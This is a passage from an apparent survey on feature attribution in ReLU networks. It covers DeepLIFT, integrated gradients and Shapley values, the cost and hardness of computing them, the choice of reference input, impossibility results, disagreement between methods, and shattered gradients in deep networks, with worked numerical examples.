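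They tested a similar case with artificial DNA sequences containing short inserted patterns called motifs. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether two particular motifs were both present. Three methods, including the Rescale rule, sometimes gave a strong match to one of these motifs a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer prevented this. They kept the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers because RevealCancel can assign credit to noise, and an inactive unit in those layers may have received only noise.

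In the bias-free example network, using RevealCancel in every layer with a zero reference gives about 2.65 to x₁ and 2.35 to x₂. The contributions through h₂ are 3.33 and 1.67, and those through h₃ are −0.69 and 0.69. The effects of h₁ on g₁ and g₂ cancel. RevealCancel therefore ranks x₁ above x₂, while the Rescale rule gives (2, 3) and ranks them the other way. Shrikumar and colleagues present RevealCancel as a better approximation of Shapley values than the Rescale rule, but here it is worse, since the exact Shapley values are (1.5, 3.5). RevealCancel averages within each unit separately, so it does not account for the same x₁ driving all three units in the first layer.

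### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues take many small steps instead of one large one. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line already covered. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

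In the biased example network with a zero reference, the pre-activation of g₁ is 5α − 1 at a fraction α of the way along the line from the reference to the input. Its gate therefore opens a fifth of the way along, while g₂ stays closed. The gradient is (0, 0) for the first fifth of the line and (1, 3) for the rest, so it averages (0.8, 2.4). Multiplying by the inputs gives (1.6, 2.4), the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. In the saturated network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, which gives 1/2 to each input.

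*Gradients of Counterfactuals* gives an example in which integrated gradients and plain gradients differ greatly. After "the shareholders claimed more", the language model gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53. Integrated gradients assigned 0.66 to "more" and smaller amounts, some negative, to the other words. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009.

### Why both methods reduce to gradient times input without biases

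In a bias-free ReLU network, integrated gradients with a zero reference equals gradient times input, because no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input, so the gradient stays constant. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves more generally that if scaling the input by any positive α multiplies the output by αᵏ, with k at least 1, then integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. Bias-free ReLU networks are the case k = 1.

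The Rescale rule also reduces to gradient times input when the network has no biases and the reference is zero. Every unit is then zero at the reference, so a ReLU's multiplier is max(0, z)/z, which is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. These values equal the ReLU's derivative, so the chain rule for multipliers becomes ordinary backpropagation. Both methods give (2, 3) for the bias-free example network.

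Hesse and colleagues use this to save time. Some developers train networks with a penalty on unwanted attributions, for instance to stop a model from relying on a feature it should ignore. The penalty requires computing attributions at every training step, and Hesse and colleagues cite a case in which integrated gradients made training thirty times slower. Removing the biases before training reduces the computation to one gradient per attribution, and they found that it had little effect on accuracy in two application areas.

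The result also limits the argument for using a reference. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* speculates that scaling works because various ReLUs switch on as the input grows, which lets the method capture each switch. In a bias-free network, scaling the input switches no ReLUs on. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule therefore miss x₁'s role in keeping g₂ closed, just as gradient times input does. To capture that role, a method has to evaluate the network at inputs off the straight line, such as (0, 1), or separate opposing influences as RevealCancel does.

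### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their method from axioms because they found no experiment that could separate errors in an attribution method from other causes. If deleting the top-ranked pixels barely changes a score, the attribution method may be wrong, but the model may also be at fault, or the deletion may have produced an image unlike anything in the training data.

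Besides completeness, they rely on three axioms:

- An input that the function doesn't depend on gets zero. The usual name for this is dummy.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions (linearity).
- Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions. This is implementation invariance.

They use the term "path method" for any method that integrates the gradient along a path from the reference to the input. Integrated gradients is the path method that uses a straight line. Citing a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, they state that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) gives a weaker form of the theorem that also allows weighted averages of path methods.

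Many methods therefore satisfy the axioms. In the bias-free example network, a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives contributions of (2, 3), while a path that raises x₂ first gives (1, 4). Both methods satisfy the axioms, and so does any weighted average of the two.

Sundararajan and colleagues single out the straight line by adding a symmetry condition. If swapping two variables never changes the function, and the variables equal each other at the input and at the reference, they should get equal attributions. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Both papers point out that averages over several paths can guarantee it too, and the Shapley value is such an average. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the entire output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each variable 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these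 answers seems "somewhat subjective". Shrikumar and colleagues had treated an even split as the right answer for the same function.

### Two networks that compute the same function

DeepLIFT is not a path method, and it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network from their example against guided backpropagation, here called f, and a second network, g:

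- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They differ only in whether the 1 is subtracted after the first ReLU or before it. That could matter only when x₁ is below 1, but then both networks output 0, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1) both output 1. With a zero reference, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
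| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Basic relevance rule, biases left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Basic relevance rule, biases get a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

In f, the pre-activation of the outer ReLU rises steadily from −1 to 1, so its gate is open for the second half of the line and its multiplier is 1/2. In g, the first ReLU has a multiplier of 2/3. The outer ReLU's pre-activation starts at 0, dips to −1/3 and then rises to 1. The outer gate is again closed for the first half of the line, but the Rescale rule uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1, so it sets the multiplier to 1. The product, 2/3, overstates the fraction of the line on which x₁ could affect the output.

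Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but generally not for ratios of differences. Such ratios multiply correctly along a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel, but not when several inputs meet at a unit, as x₁ and x₂ do here. Taking smaller steps helps, and Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients as the steps shrink.

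LRP's failure depends on how it treats biases. If the biases receive their share, the basic rule equals gradient times input, which is implementation-invariant, so the two networks get the same attributions. But the inputs' attributions then add up to 2 instead of 1, because the bias receives −1.

The main argument for invariance is that training could have produced either network. A large network can usually compute the same function with many different sets of weights, and the random starting point can determine which set training finds. If the attributions differ between these sets, they depend on which weights training happened to find. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that such attributions may carry information about the architecture as well as the function.

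One can reply that people sometimes need this information. The networks f and g carry out different computations, because g applies the threshold to x₁ alone, before x₂ has any effect, while f applies it to the difference between x₁ and x₂. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its output, perhaps to edit one of its units, needs an account that distinguishes the two. The amounts on individual paths already depend on the weights in this way, and nobody considers that a defect of the path sum.

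The reply works best for questions about hidden units. It is less convincing as a defence of DeepLIFT's input attributions, because a reader can't tell where the threshold is from the difference between (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). The difference arises because DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints to summarize a gate that stayed closed for half the line.

An invariant method can also expose an architectural flaw that affects the function. In one of the chemistry networks that Sundararajan and colleagues examined, integrated gradients gave several carbon atoms identical attributions, although they were bonded to different atoms. This happened because the network had too few convolutional layers to combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

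### Shapley values

The Shapley value treats the inputs as players who join a game one at a time. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The attribution of input i is its average effect on joining, over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that don't contain i, n is the number of inputs, and |S| is the size of S. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

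In the bias-free example network with a zero reference, the two orders of adding the inputs give contributions of (2, 3) and (1, 4), which average to the (1.5, 3.5) found earlier. Adding x₂ first moves the input to (0, 1), and adding x₁ then closes h₃ and g₂. The Shapley value therefore includes the effect of x₁ closing those gates, with a weight of one half because this happens in one of the two orders.

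For the biased version, the output is 1 with only x₁ present and 3 with only x₂ present. The Shapley values are (1, 3), compared with (1.6, 2.4) for integrated gradients. Both pairs add up to 4.

One objection to the game is that it uses mixtures of the input and the reference that may never occur. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that these mixtures can look very different from the training data, which could distort the attributions. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out at random looks strange, whereas the dimmed photographs that integrated gradients uses look fairly ordinary. But integrated gradients can also use unrealistic inputs. For example, scaling all of a molecule's features down to 40% gives an input that doesn't describe a molecule.

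### The cost of exact Shapley values

Computing Shapley values directly for an input with n features requires running the network on all 2ⁿ masked versions of that input. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) uses a special architecture to compute exact values in a single forward pass, but this doesn't help with a network that is already trained.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) derives an explicit linear model for each linear region of an ordinary ReLU network and uses these models to compute Shapley values. An input's Shapley values can depend on more than the model for its own region. At (2, 1), that model is x₁ + 3x₂, which gives Shapley values of (2, 3), but the correct values also depend on the region that contains the masked input (0, 1). With many inputs, the masked versions can fall into a huge number of regions, so using the linear models may not be a shortcut.

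Probably no efficient method works for every network. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves hardness results even for the simplest case, a single reference input. Its theorems cover networks with sigmoid units, which use a smooth S-shaped function, and recurrent ReLU networks, which read a sequence step by step. The proof uses weighted voting, in which each voter has a number of votes and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. Determining whether a given voter is powerless, meaning that their votes never change the result, is co-NP-complete. Such problems have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

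The same idea works for an ordinary ReLU network with only two hidden units. Let s be the total number of votes in favour and q the quota, both whole numbers. Then

y = ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q)

is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. If the input is "everyone votes yes" and the reference is "everyone votes no", a voter's Shapley value is zero exactly when the voter is powerless. Suppose three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes. With a quota of 5, the small voter is powerless and gets 0. With a quota of 4, the small voter can tip the result together with either large one, and gets 1/3. With three voters this is easy to check by hand, but an efficient way to compute exact Shapley values for all such networks would solve the general problem too.

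Approximating Shapley values can also be hard. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) considers a model whose output is zero for every set of inputs except possibly one. To approximate every Shapley value within a constant factor, an algorithm would have to determine whether that set exists, which is NP-hard in many settings. The paper therefore gives guarantees for a different measure of error, which treats the estimate as the solution to an optimization problem.

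For some restricted classes of network, the difficulty of computing exact SHAP values (Shapley values applied to a model's inputs) depends on the network's shape. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarized networks, in which all weights and activations are +1 or −1. For these networks, exact computation takes polynomial time if the width is fixed, but stays hard if only the depth is fixed. These results don't carry over directly to ReLU networks.

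However, the worst case may not be typical. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact values for ordinary networks without trying every set. Its algorithm starts with all sets of inputs in one group and uses techniques from neural network verification to find upper and lower bounds on the output across the group. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the group into sets that contain a particular input and sets that don't, then repeats. Once an input's effect is linear within a group, the bounds meet and the group needs no further splitting. ReLU networks suit this approach because they are linear within each region.

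On a network that classifies handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 blocks, the algorithm found the exact values in 34 seconds. There are 2⁶⁴ sets of blocks, about 18 billion billion, but the algorithm succeeded because the output was constant across many of them. On tabular data, plain enumeration was faster for up to 20 inputs but ran out of memory beyond that. The algorithm found exact values for up to 25 inputs, taking a median of about five minutes with 25. For a dataset with 60 inputs, it could only bound the values, to within 10% of the network's output. It found no useful bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, and its worst-case running time is still exponential.

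Most users estimate Shapley values from a sample of sets instead. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simpler model to the sampled outputs, computes that model's Shapley values exactly, and uses other samples to correct for its errors. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the simpler model fits badly, but a poor fit increases the variance. *Adalina* (2026) uses an adaptive linear approximation, and its main theorems also hold for the regression-adjusted method's sampling scheme.

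Boetius and colleagues used the exact values to check such estimators on neural networks with more inputs than before. Leverage score sampling was more accurate than KernelSHAP, the popular method it modifies. The regression-adjusted method, with decision trees as the simpler model, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Computing a single estimate was much faster than running the exact algorithm, but it gave no indication of the error. Repeating the estimate 100 times to measure the spread took longer than exact computation on two of the three datasets.

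### Choosing the reference

All of these methods explain the difference between the network's output at the given input and its output at the reference. The table shows integrated gradients for the bias-free example network at (2, 1), where the output is 5, with four different references.

| Reference | Output at the reference | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
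| (1, 2) | 7 | 1 | −3 |
| (−1, 0) | 3 | −1.13 | 3.13 |

With the reference (1, 1), x₂ has a contribution of zero because its value is the same in the input and the reference. For the same reason, a black pixel always gets zero when the reference is a black image, even if the network recognized the object by its black parts. With the reference (1, 2), x₂ has a negative contribution because its value is lower in the input than in the reference.

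The last reference can arise by accident. In the earlier example, a sensor records x₁ as u = x₁ + 1, so a programmer who sets the reference to all zeros has chosen x₁ = −1. The network behaves as before, but x₁ changes from a positive contributor to a negative one. Zero is therefore a safe default only if it means the same thing for every input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) proposes a requirement, called input invariance, that attributions should not depend on such shifts. Integrated gradients can meet it if the reference shifts with the data, in this case to u = 1, which restores (2, 3).

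Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. They also recommend that the reference contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly, could score zero for "elephant", but the attributions would then partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, though the black one may give cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. No word has this vector, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a natural limit for a word with no importance.

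Shrikumar and colleagues rely on knowledge of the subject to choose the reference input. For handwritten digits, they use an all-black image because black is the background. For DNA, they use the average frequency of each letter, or shuffle the sequence several times and average the results, because a string of zeros would be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey list further options, including the mean of the data, a blurred copy of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence.

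Averaging over several references makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but we still have to choose which ones to include. For Shapley values in the example network, the reference (0, 0) gives (1.5, 3.5) and the reference (1, 2) gives (1, −3). The average is (1.25, 0.25), which suggests that x₂ hardly matters, although its contribution is larger in magnitude than that of x₁ for both references. The average is small because the two contributions of x₂ have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

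When the references come from a dataset, replacement inputs can be drawn with or without regard to the inputs that remain. Marzouk and colleagues call the resulting contributions conditional values if the replacements must be plausible given the remaining inputs, and interventional values if the remaining inputs are ignored. The two agree if the inputs are independent. Suppose a network computes y = x₁, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and has an average of zero. The interventional method gives all of the output to x₁. Because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output, the conditional method gives half to x₂, even though the network ignores it. Conditional values therefore describe what each input reveals about the output, while interventional values describe the network itself but rely on combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur in the data.

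## The case that no single correct attribution exists

People who doubt that an attribution has one correct value can accept all the arithmetic so far. They object that the question "how much did this input contribute?" is incomplete until someone decides what it means for an input to be absent, what stays fixed while that input changes, and what total the attributions should add up to. A network's weights determine its output for every possible input, but they don't determine any of these choices.

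### One network, several questions

The example network at (2, 1) has already produced many pairs of numbers. Several of them are exact answers to different questions:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output rise with this input alone? | 1 | 3 | no meaning |
| How far does the output fall if this input alone goes to zero? | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| How much of the fall is due to each input if both shrink to zero in proportion? | 2 | 3 | 5 |
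| How far does the output fall on average, over both orders of removal? | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| How much of the change from (1, 1) is due to each input? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows match only by coincidence. At (10, 1), the rates of change are still 1 and 3, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 9.

Even if we agree that zero means "absent", attribution methods can still disagree. With only x₁ present the network outputs 2, and with only x₂ present it outputs 4. Together they give 5 instead of 6. The missing 1 is the signal from g₂, whose gate is open when only x₂ is present and closed when both inputs are. Gradient times input subtracts this loss from x₂, which gives (2, 3). Raising x₂ first and then x₁ subtracts it from x₁, which gives (1, 4). The Shapley value splits it evenly. Removing one input at a time subtracts it from both, so the total is only 4. The loss occurs only when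 both inputs are present, so it is hard to see what fact about the network could justify assigning it to one of them.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) divide a network's output into independent effects, which one input has by itself, and interaction effects, which need several inputs at once. They prove that fourteen attribution methods are weighted sums of these effects and differ mainly in the weights. Their proof uses Taylor expansions, which don't strictly apply to ReLU networks, so they analyze smooth approximations of the ReLU instead.

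### What a large attribution does not imply

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the sceptics' argument a sharper form. It concerns the common use of attributions to infer how the output would change if one input changed slightly and the others stayed fixed. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital might want to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark.

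The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, measured from the average output over a baseline, which may be a single reference input or a whole dataset. The second is that when the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's attribution must equal what the method would assign it for its own function alone. Bilodeau and colleagues call the second property linearity, although it is narrower than the linearity axiom discussed earlier. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

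Three networks with a single input show why this causes trouble:

- ReLU(x)
- 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)
- 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1)

All three output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. With a zero reference, completeness requires an attribution of 2 at x = 2 in every case. But near x = 2 the first output rises with x, the second is flat and the third falls.

The general proof does the same for one chosen input j among many:

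1. Choose any behaviour of the output near the current value of xⱼ.
2. Build a function that depends only on xⱼ and behaves that way nearby.
3. Farther away, bend the function until its value at the input exceeds its baseline average by any number you like.
4. The two properties then force every covered method to return that number as the attribution of xⱼ.

Repeating the construction with the same attribution value for xⱼ but the opposite behaviour gives two functions that a user cannot distinguish from that attribution. If a user relies on the attribution alone to test for a behaviour, such as "the output falls as xⱼ rises", the true positive rate plus the true negative rate cannot exceed 1 on the worst-case models, which is no better than a coin toss.

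A large positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the output doesn't depend on the input. Ruishan Liu and colleagues nonetheless made the second kind of inference in a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, where they took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

### Ways around the theorem

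The theorem applies only when the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. ReLU networks with biases are rich enough, but linear models are not, and the usual methods recover the behaviour of linear models exactly.

This argument doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It correctly describes the effect of a small enough change to an input, regardless of how the function behaves elsewhere.

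Bias-free ReLU networks are a partial exception, because their integrated gradients with a zero reference equal gradient times input, so dividing by the inputs recovers the gradient. In the example network, dividing (2, 3) by (2, 1) gives (1, 3). The gradient can't be recovered from Shapley values, because they depend only on the outputs at (2, 1), (2, 0), (0, 1) and the reference, and these outputs don't determine the gradient.

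A user can also skip attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that changes the features at random and raises an alarm if the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the aim is to detect a change in output of at least 1% when a feature changes by up to 5%. By their formula, five queries detect such a dependence on one feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten watermark pixels that may act jointly, the test takes about 20,000 queries.

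### Does the theorem matter for trained networks?

One could object that the counterexamples are artificial. Training on real data might never produce functions that bend the way these do, and Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

They give two kinds of evidence that the problem is wider. One is an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. For n = 2, x = 1, and a baseline with mean 0 and variance 3/4, the output rises with x if a is above 1/2, but the attribution is positive only if a is above 4. The slope and the attribution therefore have opposite signs for about 31% of models.

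The other is an experiment on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks trained per dataset and attributions computed for 20 test examples per network. Single features were then moved by up to 10% of their range to see whether raising a feature raised the output and whether the output depended much on that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

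The first of these tests seems unfair to methods with a reference, because it uses the sign of the attribution directly. One reference for integrated gradients was each feature's average. In a linear model with positive weights, a feature below its average then gets a negative attribution, although raising it would raise the output. Using each feature's minimum as the reference avoids this problem, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that it generally worked better. So part of the failure may come from the way the test uses attributions. The theorem allows any interpretation of them, so this criticism doesn't affect it.

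*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) raises a different objection to the reply. It proves that assigning one number to each feature fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

### How far the axioms go

One might hope that the usual axioms at least keep the answers close together. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that they do so for functions that are nearly linear. They assume completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which they call sensitivity. The argument splits a smooth function f into its linear approximation at a point x₀ and a remainder R. By linearity, the two parts can receive attributions separately. The linear part is a sum of functions of one input each, so the other two axioms determine its attributions completely. The result is

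φᵢ(f) = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x₀) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + φᵢ(R)

where x′ is the reference. With x₀ = x and a zero reference, the first term is gradient times input.

For inputs between 0 and 1, the remainder's attributions have a total length of at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of inputs, M is the largest curvature of f, and L limits how much the attributions can change when the function changes slightly. If f is linear, M is zero and every such method gives the same result.

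This bound is weak for ReLU networks, which have no curvature inside a linear region but sharp kinks at the boundaries. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network and then reducing the smoothing to zero. As the smoothing shrinks, the attributions may well converge, but the curvature at each kink grows without limit, and so does the bound. In the example network, the attributions (2, 3), (1, 4) and (1.5, 3.5) all come from methods that satisfy the three axioms, and they differ because of kinks, so the axioms guarantee agreement mainly where the methods already agreed.

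Strengthening the axioms can make them contradictory. For instance, it seems reasonable to require that an input get zero attribution if small changes to it don't change the output. This conflicts with completeness for the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The function is flat there, so the attribution should be 0, but its output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so completeness with a zero reference requires an attribution of 1.

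### Building attributions from boxes

Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore keep only linearity and start from simple indicator functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Weighted sums of these functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, so choosing attributions for the indicator functions, together with a continuity condition, determines the attributions for those continuous functions too.

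In the example with two inputs between 0 and 1, x₁ gets a score only if it lies within the box's range for x₁. That score is the box's width along x₂. If the box covers nearly every value of x₂, whether the point is inside depends mostly on x₁, so x₁ should get a higher score. When ever smaller boxes are added up, the attribution of x₁ becomes the mean output with x₁ fixed and x₂ spread evenly over its range.

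For a ReLU network there is a closed form. In region P, the network is a linear function with coefficients a_P plus a constant b_P, and the attribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ_P μⱼ(P) · (a_P · m_P + b_P)

where μⱼ(P) is the weight that the chosen average gives to the region and m_P is the region's centre of mass under that weighting. In other words, the formula evaluates each region's linear function at one central point and takes a weighted sum.

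We can apply this to the example network, with each input ranging from 0 to 2. To find the attribution of x₂, we fix x₂ = 1 and vary x₁. In one sixth of the range, g₂ is open, and the output at the centre of that region, x₁ = 1/6, is 3.67. The output at the centre of the other five sixths, x₁ = 7/6, is 4.17. Weighting each output by its share of the range gives x₂ an attribution of 4.08. The same procedure gives x₁ an attribution of 5.

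Each of these numbers is the output one would expect after learning a single input. They don't add up to the actual output and aren't meant to. The average output over the whole square is 4.11, so learning that x₁ = 2 raises the expected output by 0.89, while learning that x₂ = 1 lowers it by only 0.03, because 1 is the middle of the range for x₂.

Other weightings reproduce other methods based on averages, including ones that account for correlations between inputs. The framework makes the choice of weighting explicit but leaves it to the user. Taimeskhanov and Garreau try to find the best weighting by optimizing an evaluation score, but computing the score requires the true attributions.

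### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often these differences matter. They compared six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), KernelSHAP, and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs). They tested these on criminal-risk records with seven features, credit applications with twenty, news sentences and photographs. They used six measures of agreement, for example on which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign.

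For a neural network trained on the criminal-risk data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders on multiple records. For news sentences, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, but the rankings of whole image segments from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

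The tabular results support the sceptics' diagnosis. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which also measures contribution. But the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The same split appeared in logistic regression, which applies a fixed curve to a single weighted sum, so deep layers and gates can't be the cause.

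Practitioners have no settled way of choosing between attribution methods that disagree. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree. In a separate study, 25 people compared pairs of conflicting explanations. They tended to justify their choices by citing a method's theory or publication date, their own intuition, or habit. Of the 14 who had met such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

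*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training goal. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is poor evidence that either explanation is right.

### Five choices behind a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements between methods to five choices. The examples in the table come from the networks discussed so far.

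| Choice | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the output is when some inputs are absent | For y = x₁ with x₂ always equal to x₁, x₂ gets either nothing or half |
| Reference | What to compare the input with | (2, 3) from (0, 0), but (1, 0) from (1, 1) |
| Path | How to move from the reference to the input | (2, 3) if x₁ rises first, (1, 4) if x₂ does |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | A linear fit around (2, 1) has slopes 1 and 3 only if the altered inputs stay in the same linear region |
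| Conservation rule | What the backward pass preserves and how it divides it | (2, 3) under the basic rule, (3.33, 1.67) under the z⁺ rule |

They propose a ten-item checklist so that published studies report such choices along with the heatmap. In their view, dependence on the reference is a fault only if researchers leave the reference unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

They go too far in also arguing that a disagreement tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices. Gradient times input and removal to zero make different choices, but they always agree in a linear model. At (2, 1) they give x₁ contributions of 2 and 1, and this difference shows that a gate opens when x₁ is set to zero.

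### What remains once the question is fixed

Defenders of attribution can grant most of this and reply that a method only has to be correct for a stated question. Once the question is stated, some answers are plainly wrong. For example, guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the class, so they cannot be used to answer a question about the class.

Deng and colleagues try to narrow the choice of attributions with three principles. An input should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction effect should go only to the inputs involved, and those inputs should receive all of it. If effects in the example network are measured by switching inputs between zero and their actual values, the independent effects are 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂, and the interaction effect is −1. If each input receives between none and all of that −1, x₁ must get between 1 and 2, and x₂ between 3 and 4. Gradient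 times input and the Shapley value give attributions within these limits, but the z⁺ rule's (3.33, 1.67) and RevealCancel's (2.65, 2.35) fall outside them.

Even so, methods that satisfy all three principles can disagree. Deng and colleagues find that Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule all satisfy them. But in the version of the network where g₁ has a bias of −1, the first two give different answers. The inputs give 1 and 3 separately and 4 together, so the overall interaction is zero. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 3), while integrated gradients gives (1.6, 2.4). This is because the inputs interact at intermediate sizes, and integrated gradients divides those effects between them even though the effects cancel by the end. Shapley values are the better choice for someone who cares about switching inputs on and off, and integrated gradients for someone who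 cares about fading them in together.

Another option is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the inputs, which here gives 2 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and −1 for the pair. This avoids having to decide which input gets the −1. However, the explanation is longer, because there are far more groups of inputs than inputs, and a user who wants one number per pixel still has to choose how to divide the interactions.

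## What depth does to the backward signal

Each backward method multiplies a column of numbers by one matrix per layer. The matrices hold the weights and gates for the gradient, and the fractions for a relevance rule. The example network has only two hidden layers, so little can go wrong. Image classifiers such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have 16 and 50 layers, and over that depth the product can fail in two opposite ways. It can become so erratic that nearly identical inputs get unrelated attributions, or it can lose almost all trace of the output it started from, so that the map for "cat" is the same as the map for "dog".

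### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied erratic gradients in networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs per hidden layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. If every unit were linear, all 256 values would be equal. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs still had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

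The explanation uses the sum over active paths. In a freshly initialized network, the weights are independent and average zero, so the weight products of two different paths are uncorrelated. The gradients at two inputs are therefore correlated only through paths that are active for both. Suppose that each layer has N units, that half of them are open for each input, and that a quarter are open for both, as if coin flips had set the gates. The standard initialization gives the weights a variance of 2/N. Each layer then multiplies the variance of the gradient by N/2 × 2/N = 1 and the covariance between the two gradients by N/4 × 2/N = 1/2. After L layers, the correlation is

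1/2ᴸ

which is already below 0.001 for ten layers.

The coin-flip assumption holds on average in networks with batch normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, the share of units open for both inputs rises with depth. By layer 50, units tend to be open for every input or for none, so they hardly act as gates.

Skip connections reduce the problem by adding a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the layer. In networks with both skip connections and batch normalization, the correlation falls with depth L roughly as 1/√L. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input. In a 100-layer network without skip connections, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

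Convolutional networks behaved similarly on photographs from CIFAR-10. In two-layer networks, groups of images had visibly similar gradients. This structure soon disappeared as networks without skip connections got deeper, but it was still apparent at 50 layers in networks that had them.

All these measurements come from untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. We therefore can't infer from the measurements how noisy a trained classifier's gradient is.

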